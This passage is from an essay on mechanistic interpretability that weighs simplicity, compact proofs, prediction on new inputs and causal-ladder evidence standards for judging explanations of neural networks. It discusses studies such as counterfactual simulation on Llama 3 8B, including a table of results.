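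The simplest explanation is probably not always the true one. The sparsest description of words starting with S included the absorbed latent, and that description misrepresents a network that has separate directions. In the exhaustive searches of small networks, choosing by simplicity also left more than one explanation.

The most rigorous way to combine accuracy and simplicity is compact proofs, which Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024. A researcher turns an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation, and a good explanation gives a nearly equal guarantee with much less. Researchers can therefore compare rival explanations on a common scale, which matters because two published accounts of one network's algorithm contradict each other. But Ayonrinde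 and Jaburi acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models.

### Prediction on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues treat prediction as the main purpose of explanation. They think that causal abstraction, even with very permissive translations, is a sufficient explanation for someone interested only in one precisely defined behaviour of one network at one time. But people almost always want to know more than this. They have seen a small sample of what a model does and want to know how it will behave on other inputs, after further training, or on a task that nobody has fully specified.

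One example is a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. We might explain this by saying that she checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. If that is right and she can tell up from down, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, we should conclude that she has at most a variable for "same expression", not one for "same".

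This helps to explain why the rival circuit seems a poor implementation of the algorithm. A new kind of object has to set the variable for its pair to the right value, but no single state in the rival circuit corresponds to that variable. The translation reconstructs its value from the left pair and the answer. Geiger and colleagues expect an algorithm to predict new behaviour only if its variables correspond to states that are native to the system.

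Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing a model's variables helps to predict when it will be right. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct and tasks for which earlier work had proposed an algorithm. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Use distributed alignment search on ordinary inputs to find the subspace that holds the variable.
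2. Run the model on a new input and record its state in that subspace.
3. Insert this state into runs on other inputs that the model answers correctly.
4. Count how often the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The higher the count, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new input is right.

In the task with two names, suppose the new input is "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to". The recorded state should mean "second", because the giver is named second. When Huang and colleagues insert this state into "Tom and Mia found a coin. Tom gave it to", the answer should change from "Mia" to "Tom". If it doesn't, the model has probably not identified the giver in the new input.

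They then changed details that should not matter, such as the currency sign in a question about prices, and compared the method with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to predict errors. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores for counterfactual simulation and confidence come from the best version of each.

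| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe on the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a price is in a range, with a new currency sign | 96%, 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Two names, taken from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Recalling facts, with new examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
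| MMLU exam questions, with distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Following an instruction, with a longer prompt | 97%, 96% | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings. On unchanged MMLU questions it scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for confidence. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of subjects, which share little beyond the multiple-choice format, so the algorithm covers only a small part of what the model does.

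These results are good evidence that states with a causal role are more reliable guides than states that merely correlate with success. They fall short of Geiger and colleagues' ideal in one respect, because the method has to run the model on the new input first. It can flag a probable mistake about a price in lira, but it could not have forecast that lira would cause trouble.

The study also found that a state with a high interchange score can be a poor predictor of whether the model's answer is right. This was true of some states in early layers, even though their effects were strong and predictable. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model computes these states easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They suggest using prediction as a second test when two candidate locations for a variable have similar interchange scores.

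A circuit's reuse across tasks is another sign that an explanation of it will carry over. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a more general circuit, less tied to particular content, justifies broader trust. It describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, in which 28 neurons in layer 18 take part in both ordinary sums and questions such as which month comes six months after August. An explanation of the sums alone would leave open whether the model treats months differently. An explanation that covers both has held up on more than one kind of task, and has more of what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call unification.

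### Matching a claim to its evidence

A researcher can also make an explanation good enough by claiming less. Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the rungs of Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which go from association to intervention to counterfactual. They argue that evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one.

If activations in a layer predict refusal, a researcher can claim that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim an effect under the conditions tested, but not that the layer is the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks. To make a counterfactual claim, the researcher has to show that a particular change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded, and that result covers only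 that prompt.

Joshi and colleagues apply this to two common kinds of result. An interchange intervention can show that a group of components is sufficient to shift the answer, but not that the model needs them, since another path through the model might have the same effect. Researchers can run the swap both ways, putting a state from a successful run into a failing one and a state from a failing run into a successful one. A steering vector that makes a model polite can be used to control politeness, but to claim that the model represents politeness, a researcher should also show that the vector works on other kinds of text, that it doesn't change other behaviour, and that its effects combine sensibly with the rest of the computation.

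Joshi and colleagues seem too pessimistic about counterfactual claims, the top rung of the causal ladder, when applied to networks. They call these claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, and leave open when activation patching gives a true counterfactual answer. A doctor can't both give a drug to a patient and withhold it, so can't observe what would have happened otherwise. Someone studying a network can run the same prompt with and without a change while everything else stays the same. For one specified change to one prompt, the second run seems to give the counterfactual answer. It is harder to say which change amounts to "removing refusal", and whether the result extends to other prompts, but ordinary intervention experiments have these difficulties too.

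### Pluralism and its limits

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that no explanation is best for everyone, because people start with different concepts, find different explanations easy to follow, and want explanations for different purposes. Dmitry Vaintrob made the related point in 2025 that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that one must also choose how to measure precision.

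Knowing that pythia-1b uses whether the subject is singular or plural is probably enough to predict whether it will write "is" or "are" after a short phrase. To change the verb without disturbing anything else, one needs to know which components to change. To guarantee the right verb in every sentence, one would also need to know how other features interfere and which backup routes take over when a component fails.

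Pluralism risks excusing weak explanations. If every explanation is good for some purpose, a researcher whose explanation fails on new prompts can always reply that it was never meant to cover them. Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and colleagues to judge interpretability work by its success on measurable stand-ins for the real goal. Joshi and colleagues argue that such success is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the stand-in but fail at the goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder latents, which failed when the data changed.

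This objection counts against vague purposes more than against pluralism. Joshi and colleagues themselves let the required evidence vary with the task. Classifying inputs by a linear rule requires recovering the features only up to an invertible linear mixture. Steering may require only the right subspace for a group of related concepts, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual directions. The more demanding purposes rule out some explanations that are good enough for the less demanding ones.

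A purpose can settle whether an explanation is good enough only if the researcher states it before the test, along with the inputs it covers and the size of error it allows. For example, one Llama latent is labelled "references to coffee" but also responds to "coffin". The label might be good enough for sorting restaurant reviews, where "coffin" rarely appears, but it is wrong for steering a model that writes obituaries. A researcher who had named that steering task as the purpose at the start would have had a reason to test the word "coffin".
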